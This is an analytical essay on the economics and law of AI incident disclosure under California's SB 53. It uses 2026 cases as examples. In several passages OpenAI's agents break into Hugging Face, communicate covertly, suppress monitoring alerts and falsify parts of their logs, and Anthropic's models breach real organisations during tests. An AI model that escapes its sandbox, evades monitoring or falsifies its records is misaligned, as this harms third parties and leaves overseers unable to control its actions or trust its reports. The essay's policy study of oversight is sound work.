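Proof usually costs money, so some sellers do better by saying nothing, however sceptical their buyers are. Jovanovic (1982), in *Truthful Disclosure of Information*, and the accounting researcher Robert Verrecchia, in a 1983 paper, added this cost to the theory of disclosure. An AI developer that has had no incidents must decide whether proving this is worth the money, while one that has had an incident must decide whether reporting it would harm the company more than keeping quiet.

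### The price of proof

Take the sellers from Grossman's market, but measure quality from 0 to 1 and charge each seller an amount c to prove it. Suppose every seller below some quality t stays silent. Buyers then value a silent seller's item at t/2, the average for that group. A seller at exactly t gets t − c by disclosing and t/2 by staying silent. At the cut-off these must be equal:

t − c = t/2, so t = 2c

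If c, the cost of proving an item's worth, is 0.1, the bottom fifth of sellers stay silent and buyers pay them 0.1 each. A seller whose item is worth 0.15 is underpaid, but would keep only 0.05 after paying for proof. If c reaches 0.5, nobody discloses, because even the best seller would keep only 0.5 and could get that much by staying silent with everyone else.

Verrecchia applied the idea to company managers. In the model, as described in Zhu's slides on the paper, a manager privately learns something about the value of a risky asset, and disclosing it reduces that value by a "proprietary cost". Such costs arise when the information is useful to others, such as competitors. The manager withholds any news at or below a threshold. For an AI developer, proprietary costs could easily exceed an auditor's fee, because complete logs would show how it trains and tests its models.

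Jovanovic concludes that markets produce too much disclosure and that governments should subsidise sales made without disclosure. The example above shows how that could be true. Disclosure moves money from worse sellers to better ones, but it doesn't improve the items. When c is 0.1, four-fifths of sellers pay to disclose, and sellers overall keep an average of 0.42 after that cost, compared with 0.5 if nobody disclosed. Jovanovic finds no support for mandatory disclosure either, but warns that the results seem to depend on special features of the model, particularly the assumption that nobody can misrepresent quality. The results also concern goods for sale, whereas an incident report can help people who never deal with the developer, for instance by prompting them to fix the same weakness in their own systems.

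A developer that has had no incidents, and could buy proof of that, would face a version of the sellers' problem. In the earlier example of 100 developers, 20 have had an incident. Suppose an audit certificate costs $3 million, and a developer would lose $10 million in business if customers were certain it had had an incident, and proportionately less if they were less sure. When no developer has a certificate, customers put the chance of an incident at 20%, so each developer loses $2 million. A developer with no incidents therefore won't buy a certificate, because it would spend $3 million to avoid losing $2 million.

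If the other 79 clean developers all had certificates, though, customers would be about 95% sure that the remaining one had had an incident, and a certificate would save it about $9.5 million. An industry can therefore remain in a state where no clean developer has a certificate, or in one where they all do. The tipping point comes when about 34 of the 80 clean developers have certificates, because the chance that a developer without one has had an incident then passes 30%. An industry without certificates may therefore contain many clean developers that would each buy one if enough others did.

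### Report or stay silent?

A developer that has had an incident already has the evidence, so what it needs is a reason to file it. If it cares only about money, it will report when:

chance of being found out × penalty > cost of reporting

If a developer that stays silent has a 5% chance of being found out and would face SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million, its expected cost is $50,000. That is 0.01% of annual revenue for the smallest company that the law counts as "large". The expected cost may be lower because the fine depends on the severity of the violation.

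The form is short, but engineers have to establish what happened, lawyers will want to check every statement, and a report may lead to further questions. The developer reports if all this costs $30,000, but if it costs $200,000, the developer stays silent unless the chance of discovery is above 20%. Once the cost passes $1 million, the fine can't make reporting worthwhile even if discovery is certain. From January 2027, a large developer that also hides the incident from New York risks a second fine of up to $1 million, which would double the expected cost of silence to $100,000.

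The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. The figures below are illustrative, except for the maximum fine and the absence of a fine for smaller developers.

| Situation | Chance of being found out | Cost if found out | Expected cost of silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller developer, no SB 53 fine | 5% | $0 | $0 |
| Large developer, fine only | 5% | $1 million | $50,000 |
| Ten employees know, and each might talk | 40% | $1 million | $400,000 |
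| An outside victim has noticed | 60% | $1 million | $600,000 |
| Fine plus $20 million in lost business | 5% | $21 million | $1.05 million |

The third row assumes that each of ten employees has an independent 5% chance of telling the authorities. Real colleagues influence one another, so the true chance could be higher or lower. SB 53 protects some employees from retaliation, but staff may still worry about their jobs. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent safety evaluators. One of them had been the company's contact with outside organisations reviewing the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI said that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. They had allegedly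 spoken to evaluators, not reported a danger to the Attorney General, but the firings might still discourage colleagues from speaking up.

A developer has a harder time hiding an incident that has outside victims. OpenAI couldn't have kept the whole July breach secret, because Hugging Face published the news first. When an incident is confined to a developer's own systems, no outside victim can reveal it, and watchdog groups can't easily detect it either. In February 2026, OpenAI disputed one group's claim that it had broken California's new AI safety law with a model release (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Outsiders can compare a public release with the law's requirements, but they can't check confidential files for a missing incident report. Silence should therefore count as stronger evidence against incidents with outside victims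 than against those that only insiders would know about.

A developer may stay silent to protect its reputation, since customers may leave if it admits to an incident. Silence is also risky, because customers may forgive an incident more readily than a cover-up. Confidential filing reduces the risk of losing customers but doesn't remove it, because the Act lets OES pass reports to other state agencies. Companies that suffer cyberattacks face a similar choice, and some have not disclosed the attacks.

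Many companies also obey reporting laws without calculating whether doing so benefits them. Their lawyers tell them that a report is due, and they file it. In Farina and colleagues' laboratory experiment, a minority of senders gave up money to avoid misleading a receiver, even though nothing obliged them to be candid. The calculation therefore doesn't reliably predict what any particular developer will do. It is more useful for identifying situations in which a regulator would be relying on good faith alone. Those may be most situations at smaller developers, which face no SB 53 fine.

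### Making confession cheaper

A state that wants more reports can raise the penalty for silence or the chance of discovery. It can also reduce what a developer stands to lose by reporting. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, showed how an authority can do this without encouraging people to cause more harm.

In one model of self-reporting, an authority examines people at random and fines those it finds to have caused harm. It offers a smaller, certain fine to anyone who reports the harm before being examined. People who have caused harm accept the offer if the smaller fine is no greater than the full fine multiplied by the chance of being examined. If the authority sets the smaller fine equal to that product, people who cause harm expect to pay the same amount whether or not they report, so the offer doesn't change how many people choose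 to cause harm.

Suppose that 100 firms out of 1,000 cause some harm, the authority examines 5% of firms, and the full fine is $1 million. Without self-reporting, the authority examines 50 firms, catches about 5 of the 100 and collects about $5 million. If it instead offers a $50,000 fine to firms that report, all 100 accept. It still collects $5 million, but it examines only 45 firms, which is 5% of the other 900. It also learns of about 95 harmful acts it would otherwise have missed. Firms that dislike risk gain too, because they pay a known amount instead of risking a large fine.

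Kaplow and Shavell find that in the best version of the scheme everyone who causes harm reports it and nobody else does. The reporting probability r is then 1, and silence rules an incident out. Their argument also covers a firm that takes precautions and reports only when harm occurs, as with a discharge of pollutants, which is closer to the position of an AI developer. (The firm still has to know about the harm.)

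The scheme works only if the authority keeps examining firms that stay silent. In the example, those 45 examinations would find nothing, because every firm with something to report has reported it. But if the authority cut them to save money, firms would have no reason to accept the $50,000 fine. If a regulator never catches anyone, its enforcement record wouldn't show whether its system is perfect or useless.

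If the authority in the example charged nothing to firms that report, they would still report, but a firm considering a dangerous shortcut would no longer expect to lose $50,000 by taking it, so more firms might take it. Kaplow and Shavell therefore set the reduced fine equal to, or slightly below, the expected cost of staying silent.

The harder problem for AI incidents is that no single authority controls the consequences of reporting. In the model, a firm that reports pays the smaller fine and faces no further penalty, but a developer that reports to OES has no such guarantee. Even if California waived every fine under SB 53, the developer could still face claims under other state laws, federal investigations and lawsuits from customers or victims. Leniency from OES would do little to encourage reporting by a developer that was mainly worried about those.

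### What followed OpenAI's disclosures

OpenAI announced on July 21, 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Investigations followed, and California sued OpenAI less than four months after the announcement. The investigations show how many authorities can respond to one incident.

Fifteen states demanded transparency and accountability from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California opened a formal investigation into the incident in September and, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), served an investigative subpoena at the end of that month. Law360's headline *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* indicates that California was not the first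 to subpoena the company. In mid-October, the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, according to "FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents" (CBS News, October 2026).

OpenAI kept disclosing incidents during this period. Duball reports that in an update on September 30, OpenAI said it had notified 100 outside organisations about "misaligned activity" by its models. The notices covered cases in which models had bypassed an organisation's security controls, might have made an online service less available, or had otherwise harmed a website or service.

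Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the suit on November 16. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and ignored or missed warning signs in the weeks before the breach. It also alleges that the company misled customers and the public about its safeguards. According to the state, OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing, and answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. No court has ruled on these allegations.

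The state is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, both much older than SB 53. It wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged conduct (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It also wants the company to restore money that people and organisations lost, and to pay $2,500 per violation for each defendant found responsible (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

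The total could be small or enormous, depending on how the court counts violations. If it counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI companies, the penalties would come to $400,000, less than one maximum fine under SB 53. If it counted a violation for every customer who had received a misleading assurance, a million customers would mean $2.5 billion per defendant. A developer deciding whether to report an incident can't easily estimate that risk, and a cautious one may plan for penalties near the top of the range.

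OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The company pointed to the technical report it had published, an independent report it had commissioned, its notices to affected organisations and its stronger safeguards. It also said it had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and would continue to.

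### Disclosure or conduct?

The state's case is mostly about OpenAI's conduct. If OpenAI ran dangerous tests without adequate safeguards and misled people about them, it did so whether or not it later published anything. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office's press release announcing the suit, also focuses on how OpenAI developed and tested its models. Hugging Face had already made the breach public, so OpenAI could hardly have avoided an investigation by staying silent.

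Some of the state's evidence came from OpenAI, and a company that had published less would have given the state less to quote. Boone reports that Bonta cited OpenAI's announcement in early October that AI agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. He also cited its later research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. OpenAI also supplied the count of more than 80 losses of control, though it gave that figure to investigators and not to the public.

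OpenAI's complaint about being singled out doesn't show that the state is punishing candour. OpenAI's models were behind the best-known incident of the year, and an attorney general with limited staff might well start with that case. The state also objects to how little OpenAI disclosed and alleges that it held back the full list of incidents, which would make no sense if the aim were to punish openness. California appears to be suing over conduct, using disclosures as part of its evidence, and treating incomplete answers as a further wrong.

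Other developers may still learn to stay silent. Suppose only a developer's own staff know about an incident, and its lawyers estimate a 10% chance that reporting it would lead to a lawsuit costing $20 million. Reporting then has an expected cost of $2 million, twice the maximum SB 53 fine, so the fine alone would not make reporting cheaper than silence even if discovery were certain. But hiding the incident could also lead to a lawsuit. If discovery would bring the maximum fine and a 50% chance of the same lawsuit, it would cost $11 million on average, and reporting would be cheaper once the chance of discovery passed about 18%. If discovery made the lawsuit certain, that threshold would fall to about 10%.

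A developer's decision to stay silent therefore depends a great deal on whether it expects the state to treat developers that hide incidents more harshly than those that report them. The OpenAI case shows that the state will object when a company under investigation withholds information. It doesn't show how the state would treat a developer that promptly reported an incident nobody else knew of, which is the situation that matters most for interpreting silence. California could influence developers' expectations by saying publicly how much credit a prompt report would earn.

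California filed the suit less than three weeks before December 5, 2026, so it is too early to tell whether it has discouraged anyone from reporting. The suit also can't explain Google's seven weeks of public silence about its own models, which came before it. If the suit does discourage reporting, OES won't be able to tell from its files alone.

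## Could a developer have had an incident without knowing it?

Fines and leniency can influence a developer only if it knows it has something to report. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, announced that its models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during testing, the first in April. It had gone about three months without knowing, and found out only days before the announcement by searching its old records. An absence of reports can mean that a developer is hiding an incident or that it doesn't know about one, so an observer needs some way to judge how likely each explanation is.

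### When the audience can't tell who knows

Firms may withhold information even when disclosing it costs nothing. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose disclosure would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. Verrecchia's proprietary cost can't explain this. One answer is that investors don't know whether the manager has any information to withhold. Jung and Kwon (1988) developed this idea further in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*.

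Take the sellers from Grossman's market again, with quality spread evenly from 0 to 1 and free proof. This time each seller has only a probability p of knowing the quality of its own item. A seller who doesn't know has nothing to disclose and can't prove its ignorance. Sellers who do know disclose when quality is above some threshold t and stay silent below it. Two groups are then silent:

- sellers who know nothing, a share 1 − p of the total, whose items are worth 1/2 on average
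- sellers who know and are hiding it, a share p × t, whose items are worth t/2 on average

Buyers can't separate the groups, so they pay every silent seller the average across both. At the threshold, as *The Kind of Silence* (2022) sets out, an informed manager is indifferent between disclosing and withholding, so that average must equal t:

[(1 − p)/2 + p × t²/2] / [(1 − p) + p × t] = t

This rearranges to p × t² + 2(1 − p) × t − (1 − p) = 0, and the positive solution is

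t = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p))

If p is 0.75, t is one third. A quarter of all sellers don't know what their items are worth, and another quarter know that their items are worth less than one third and keep quiet. So half of all sellers are silent, and half of the silent ones don't know what their items are worth.

Those two shares match at every value of p, because both equal √(1 − p). A few uninformed sellers can therefore make it possible for many more to conceal what they know. If only 1% of sellers are uninformed, 10% stay silent, and nine out of ten of those are concealing something. If every seller is informed, t falls to 0 and the market unravels as Grossman and Milgrom described.

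Buyers would be wrong to assume the worst of every silent seller. At p = 0.75, silent sellers' items are worth one third on average, but these buyers would value them at 0. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, a later article by Dye, calls "sophisticated skepticism" inappropriate in this setting because some silent sellers have nothing to disclose. Buyers should still become more suspicious as p rises. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) shows that, for a given threshold, a silent sender is more likely to be concealing something if it was more likely to be informed.

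### Reading a developer's silence

An absence of incident reports is more reassuring when developers are better at detecting incidents, because developers without incidents don't file reports either. In the earlier example, 20 of 100 developers have had an incident. If half of the 20 detect it and 80% of those report it, eight developers file reports. The 92 silent developers consist of 80 with no incident, 10 with an incident they don't know about, and 2 that are hiding one. The chance that a silent developer has had an incident is about 13%, and if it has had one, the odds are five to one that it doesn't know.

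Now suppose all 20 detect their incidents. Sixteen report them and 4 hide them. The chance that a silent developer has had an incident falls to about 5%, although the number of developers concealing one doubles from 2 to 4. Better detection therefore gives a regulator more reason to believe that a silent developer has had no incident. But if an unreported incident later surfaces at a developer with excellent monitoring, the developer probably knew about it, so the regulator has more reason to doubt its honesty.

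Dye's model is also a poor fit in how it treats detection. *The Kind of Silence* takes the probability that information reaches management as fixed from outside and unrelated to the state of the firm. But an AI developer decides how much monitoring to pay for, and some incidents are much easier to notice than others. Somebody will notice an incident that crashes an internal system, but may not notice one in which a model quietly does something it shouldn't and then finishes its task. The detection probability d is therefore lower for quiet incidents, so silence is weaker evidence against them.

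### Anthropic looks through its records

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of the company's past records for incidents it had missed at the time. The search began on July 23, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure two days earlier. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day, after finding runs in which a model might have reached the internet, and had identified all three incidents by the next day.

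The review covered 141,006 evaluation runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. Six of them, or about one in 23,500, contained a break-in. Four of the six affected the same organisation, and the other two affected one organisation each. The prompts had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that provided the test environment, had left the connection open without either company knowing.

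A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explained why nobody had noticed. The company had focused much of its monitoring on its own staff's use of AI agents and had overlooked evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all". It monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

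Random sampling is a poor way to find something this rare. A 1% sample of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six incident runs. A 10% sample would have had a 47% chance of including at least one, but well under a 1% chance of including a run from each of the three incidents. The reviewer would also have had to recognise the incident in a sampled run.

The company had not looked for incidents of this kind before July 23, so d was close to 0 until then, however honest the company was. Its silence up to that day therefore did not show whether any had occurred.

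On July 27, Anthropic contacted the three affected organisations, and the two it was able to reach had not noticed the intrusions. An outside victim makes an incident harder to hide only if the victim finds out, so a regulator shouldn't put much weight on an absence of complaints.

After the search, silence about the same runs was stronger evidence that they contained no incident, because someone had now read them looking for one. It still wasn't complete reassurance, since the review looked for models reaching the internet from test environments and could provide little evidence about other kinds of incident. By September 9, Anthropic had disclosed a fourth break-in, according to its "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents" (September 2026).

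A disclosure that follows soon after somebody else's bad news can also be read less charitably, as a sign that the discloser had been withholding information. Jung and Kwon suggest that investors can sometimes tell when managers have done this. If investors learn bad news independently and managers then disclose that things are less bad than feared, the managers probably knew before. In the uniform example with p = 0.75, suppose all the sellers have been silent and buyers then discover that every item is worth less than 0.3. The threshold drops to 0.1, so informed sellers with items worth between 0.1 and 0.3 disclose their values to show that theirs aren't the worst, which reveals that they knew those values earlier and withheld them.

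Anthropic's announcement drew several contrasts with OpenAI's incident, including that Anthropic's most recent model had stopped when it realised its target was real. Anthropic gave the date on which it says it first knew. An investigator could check whether it had known earlier by using access records that show who opened the transcripts and when. The speed of the search fits Anthropic's account, but a company that already knew where to look would also have been fast.

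### The warnings OpenAI had

OpenAI had more to go on before its models broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13. The technical report that OpenAI published in August lists several signs that its staff and systems had already picked up:

- Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, through which agents were communicating, and saw instances of internet access that the company had not allowed.
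- On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation, and on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't have to stop.
- On July 5, after an internal system had become unavailable, responders found that agents had compromised it at administrator level. They took it offline and put new restrictions in place. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7.

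According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know at that time that the message board existed or understand why the agents' communication mattered. The activity that ended in the Hugging Face breach began on July 8.

OpenAI then failed to recognise the breach as its own. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had attacked it, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected. Another internal alert followed on July 19. OpenAI's investigators did not find evidence connecting the two events until July 20, a week after the break-in had ended. If a regulator had asked OpenAI on July 17 whether its models had attacked anyone that month, the company might have said no in good faith.

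Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported that the company had "missed and failed to act on" the signs. OpenAI said more mildly that, with hindsight, some of them "could have triggered an earlier response". The May observation and the July 5 findings were clear enough for people to notice at the time, although hindsight makes such signs look clearer than they were. In July they acted on them, but without drawing the larger conclusion.

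Dye's model doesn't cover this case, because a sender in the model either has the information or doesn't, while a company can have it in pieces. Before a company can report an incident, the incident must leave a record, something must flag the record, a person must understand what it means, and that person must tell somebody with the authority to report it. If each step has a 90% chance of success, d is only 66%. Anthropic had the records, but nothing had flagged them. OpenAI's tools flagged the activity, but the later steps of understanding it and passing it up failed. A regulator who asked only whether a developer had monitoring software would have found nothing wrong at OpenAI.

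A company's "discovery" of an incident also becomes harder to date. If an engineer sees an incident in May and an executive understands it in July, a reporting deadline that runs from discovery could start on either date. Nobody could have reported the Hugging Face breach in June, though, because none of the early signs was the breach itself.

### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI brought in outsiders, but their investigation does not settle what the company knew and when. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR's resulting report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), examines the agents at length but was not meant to judge the company.

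OpenAI limited the period under investigation to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, which excluded the May observation. The alerts of June 27 and July 5 fell within that period, but virtually all the transcripts the investigators reviewed dated from July 7 or later. The agreed questions also left out how effective the company's safeguards were, how well it had investigated the incident, how it planned to fix the problem, and whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern of similar incidents. The last omission matters most for judging what else might have gone unreported. Mission Local noted that Reuters had since tied OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German website.

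The lack of criticism of OpenAI's response in METR's report is not evidence that the response was good. If the investigators had no mandate to look for a failure, there was almost no chance that they would report one. "There's an open question of what OpenAI knew and when the company knew it," Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the think tank Encode AI, told Mission Local.

Within their limits, the investigators had unusually good access. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts and twice invited them back to fill gaps they had pointed out. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but METR stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. The investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. They said this had influenced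 some of their judgment calls in drafting and editing, but they stood by their substantive conclusions.

In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, the investigators found that agents had falsified small parts of the record. They saw no larger falsification, but could not rule out having missed more sophisticated cases. Even a developer that reads all its old transcripts may therefore not reach d = 1.

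### Reasons not to look

The reporting deadlines in California and New York depend on what the developer knows or believes, so a developer that never searches its records never triggers them. New York's deadline may run from when the developer determines that an incident occurred, which could also tempt a company that has seen something odd to put off deciding what it was.

In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, the economists Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) reached a conclusion they called paradoxical: "only if disclosure is mandatory will a seller not test and disclose". Suppose testing is free. Without a duty to disclose, buyers won't believe a seller who claims not to have tested, because a seller with a bad result would claim the same. Buyers therefore assume the worst of a seller who publishes nothing, which pushes the seller to test and publish. If disclosure is mandatory and everyone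 complies, the claim becomes believable, because a seller who had tested would have had to publish the result. Buyers will then pay the price of an average untested item, and the seller can accept that price without testing.

The earlier market roughly shows how much the incentive changes. When p is 0.75 and disclosure is voluntary, a silent seller receives 1/3. A seller who tests receives the item's true value if that is higher and 1/3 if it isn't, which averages 5/9, so the test is worth about 0.22. If sellers must publish every result, buyers know that a silent seller has no result, and that seller receives 1/2. Testing also earns 1/2 on average, so the test is worth nothing and a seller wouldn't pay even a small amount for it.

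Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, studied firms that must pay to learn how dangerous their products are. These firms can change their prices once they know the risk, so testing is still worth something to them under a duty to disclose, though less than it would be without one. Mandatory disclosure makes better use of the information firms already hold, but voluntary disclosure leads them to gather more, so either rule can be better. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, is more favourable to mandatory disclosure, finding that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to acquire information and that a duty on sellers to disclose is socially desirable.

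The case against mandatory disclosure is weaker for AI incidents than for products. In models of product disclosure, firms test more when disclosure is voluntary because they hope for a good result to show customers. An AI developer that searches for incidents and finds none can't easily prove it, so removing the duty to report would give it little more reason to search. But the duty does take away the option of quietly fixing whatever a search finds, and a developer that valued that option could search less under a reporting law.

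Anthropic's review doesn't show how much a legal duty to report incidents discourages developers from searching their records. To its credit, the company searched while SB 53 was in force, but Mission Local reported that the law didn't cover the incidents Anthropic found. A developer is most tempted not to search when it suspects that its records contain something it would be legally required to report.

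### Reasons to look anyway

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that last year's test records contain an incident nobody noticed. Searching the records would cost $500,000, and dealing with a report would cost another $2 million if there was an incident, so searching costs $700,000 on average. If the developer doesn't search and there was an incident, there is a 20% chance that someone else exposes it, at a cost of $10 million. Not searching therefore costs $200,000 on average, which makes it the better financial choice on these figures. The search figure is plausible, since METR's investigators estimate that they used about $400,000 worth of model credits on their 1,300 or so transcripts, most of them extremely long.

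But when an incident goes unnoticed, the fault that caused it often goes unrepaired. If there is also a 30% chance that the fault causes a second incident costing $20 million, and a search would prevent it, then not looking costs $800,000 and searching is cheaper. Developers that expect their models to become more capable should expect the second incident to be worse than the first. Preventing that second incident is probably the strongest reason to look, and it applies even without a regulator. After its review, Anthropic built a system that can block a model's attempt to escape a test environment, end the task and alert a human. A company that didn't know about its incidents would have had less reason to build one.

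Observers can also draw conclusions from a developer's failure to look for incidents. In the basic version of Polinsky and Shavell's model, a firm that hasn't tested its product is no more dangerous than average, because it knows nothing about the product's risk. But they point out that if firms have some idea of their risk beforehand, consumers should infer from a decision not to test that the product is more harmful than average. The same would apply to a developer that had seen a few worrying transcripts and then decided against a full search. It would apply much less to a developer that had never thought of searching, which may have been true of several companies before July 2026. That explanation is harder to believe now that Anthropic has found its three incidents within two days of starting and urged other developers to carry out similar reviews.

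A developer that has recently searched for incidents has a reason to say so. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) models people who hold an accurate but ageing observation of something that keeps changing, and who can pay to certify how old the observation is. People with fresh observations certify them, while those with sufficiently stale ones all stay silent. By analogy, a company that went through its test records last week would gladly disclose the date, but one that last did so in 2025 would prefer not to. The date wouldn't prove that the search was thorough, but a regulator could use it to see which months without reports had been checked.

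## Who decides whether an event had to be reported?

A developer that finds something alarming in its records still has to decide whether the law covers it. In the chain d × j × f, j is the chance that a developer judges a detected incident reportable. The developer makes this decision first and usually alone, using a definition that lawyers, journalists and legislators have interpreted differently.

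### The four categories

California, New York and Illinois share one definition of a critical safety incident. In the text that the California Legislature passed, any of four events qualifies:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or their alteration or theft, results in death or bodily injury
- a "catastrophic risk" comes about and causes harm
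- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage. In the incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

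The first three categories all require actual harm, and the bar can be very high. Suppose a model escaped its developer's control and destroyed $900 million of property without hurting anyone. On Arnold and Llerena's reading, which applies the 50-person and $1 billion figures to the second category, the developer would have to report this only if the fourth category applied. The theft of a model's weights wouldn't qualify under the first category unless it led to an injury. The law's whistleblower chapter has a wider version of the first category that includes property damage. That version helps define which employees are protected, but it doesn't extend the duty to report.

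Near misses are therefore reportable only under the fourth category, which summaries of the law often leave out. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) listed only the other three. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* described the duty as covering only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. The California State Assembly's briefing paper for an August hearing, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), mentioned only death, bodily injury and damage above $1 billion. A compliance team that relied on any of these summaries would not report near misses.

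### Was the Hugging Face breach reportable?

Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and the financial damage was limited, so only the fourth category could apply. Arnold and Llerena examined its elements that month and found each uncertain.

The models had got past OpenAI's restrictions on them and tried to complete its test with stolen information. Arnold and Llerena accept that this may count as deceiving the developer. But the models may have just used every available means of solving the task, and in July no public evidence showed whether they had tried to hide their actions. In late August, METR reported that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, as Mission Local noted. That finding makes deception easier to argue, but a false log entry could still be an attempt to make work look finished, and the fourth category requires an attempt to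 subvert controls or monitoring.

The breach also began during an evaluation. According to KQED, the law "expressly excludes" the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability in a closed environment, and as far as they knew, OpenAI hadn't designed the test to elicit an attack on a real company. The wording favours their reading, because the law excludes only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. If the exclusion covered every test, a developer could repeatedly lose control of unreleased models during testing and never owe a report under the fourth category.

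Arnold and Llerena think the hardest element to satisfy is "materially increased catastrophic risk". An intrusion that injured nobody falls far short of mass casualties. Autonomous hacking can make the consequences of a model's actions worse, but so can most improvements in AI capability.

There is also a reasonable case that the breach had to be reported. The definition of catastrophic risk specifically includes unsupervised cyberattacks and evasion of the developer's control, and the breach involved both. The breach was smaller in scale than the definition requires, but the fourth category requires a demonstrated increase in risk, not the damage itself. The Act also directs that it be "liberally construed", and one of its stated purposes is to help the government respond when advanced capabilities emerge that may threaten the public. However, the Act gives no baseline for judging whether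 risk has increased, so a developer whose benchmarks had already shown that a model was good at hacking could argue that a real break-in did not demonstrate any increase.

A breach is reportable only if all three elements are present. A lawyer who gave the three independent chances of 70%, 80% and 30% would put the chance that the breach was reportable at about 17%. This uncertainty also weakens the threat of a fine. If a court had a 17% chance of finding the incident reportable, the $50,000 expected cost of not reporting in the earlier example would fall to about $8,500.

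Arnold and Llerena object that the test requires answers too early. It often takes an investigation to establish whether a model was being deceptive or whether an incident points to greater danger, and reports are meant to bring out that kind of information.

The reporting form makes it harder for a developer to report an incident it is unsure about, because the developer must explain why the incident qualifies. For a near miss, it would have to explain why the incident counts as its model deceiving it and demonstrating materially increased catastrophic risk. It could hedge, but its lawyers might still dislike sending such a statement to a state that can sue it. SB 53 has no equivalent of the EU's assurance that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

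### "Did not meet the threshold"

A California official gave the state's view of the breach on August 10, 2026, at a joint hearing of two State Assembly committees. According to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked whether OES had received any reports through its portal. Jonathan Snow, the OES deputy director responsible for homeland security, didn't answer directly. Snow said OES was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the incidents, and that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold".

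Snow didn't explain which part of the definition the breach didn't meet. Bauer-Kahan then listed the requirements as computing power, spending, death or injury to 50 people, or $1 billion in damage. Neither mentioned the deception category during this exchange, although it was the only one that could have applied. OES may have considered it in private, but that would have been before METR published its evidence about the falsified logs.

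OpenAI itself hadn't reached a view on how to classify the breach. Earlier in the hearing, its witness declined to give a "categorical legal or policy classification" until the company had finished investigating. On July 20, OpenAI had found evidence linking its models to the breach. If the breach was a critical safety incident, and the 15 days ran from that date, a report was due by August 4. The company was still publicly undecided on August 10.

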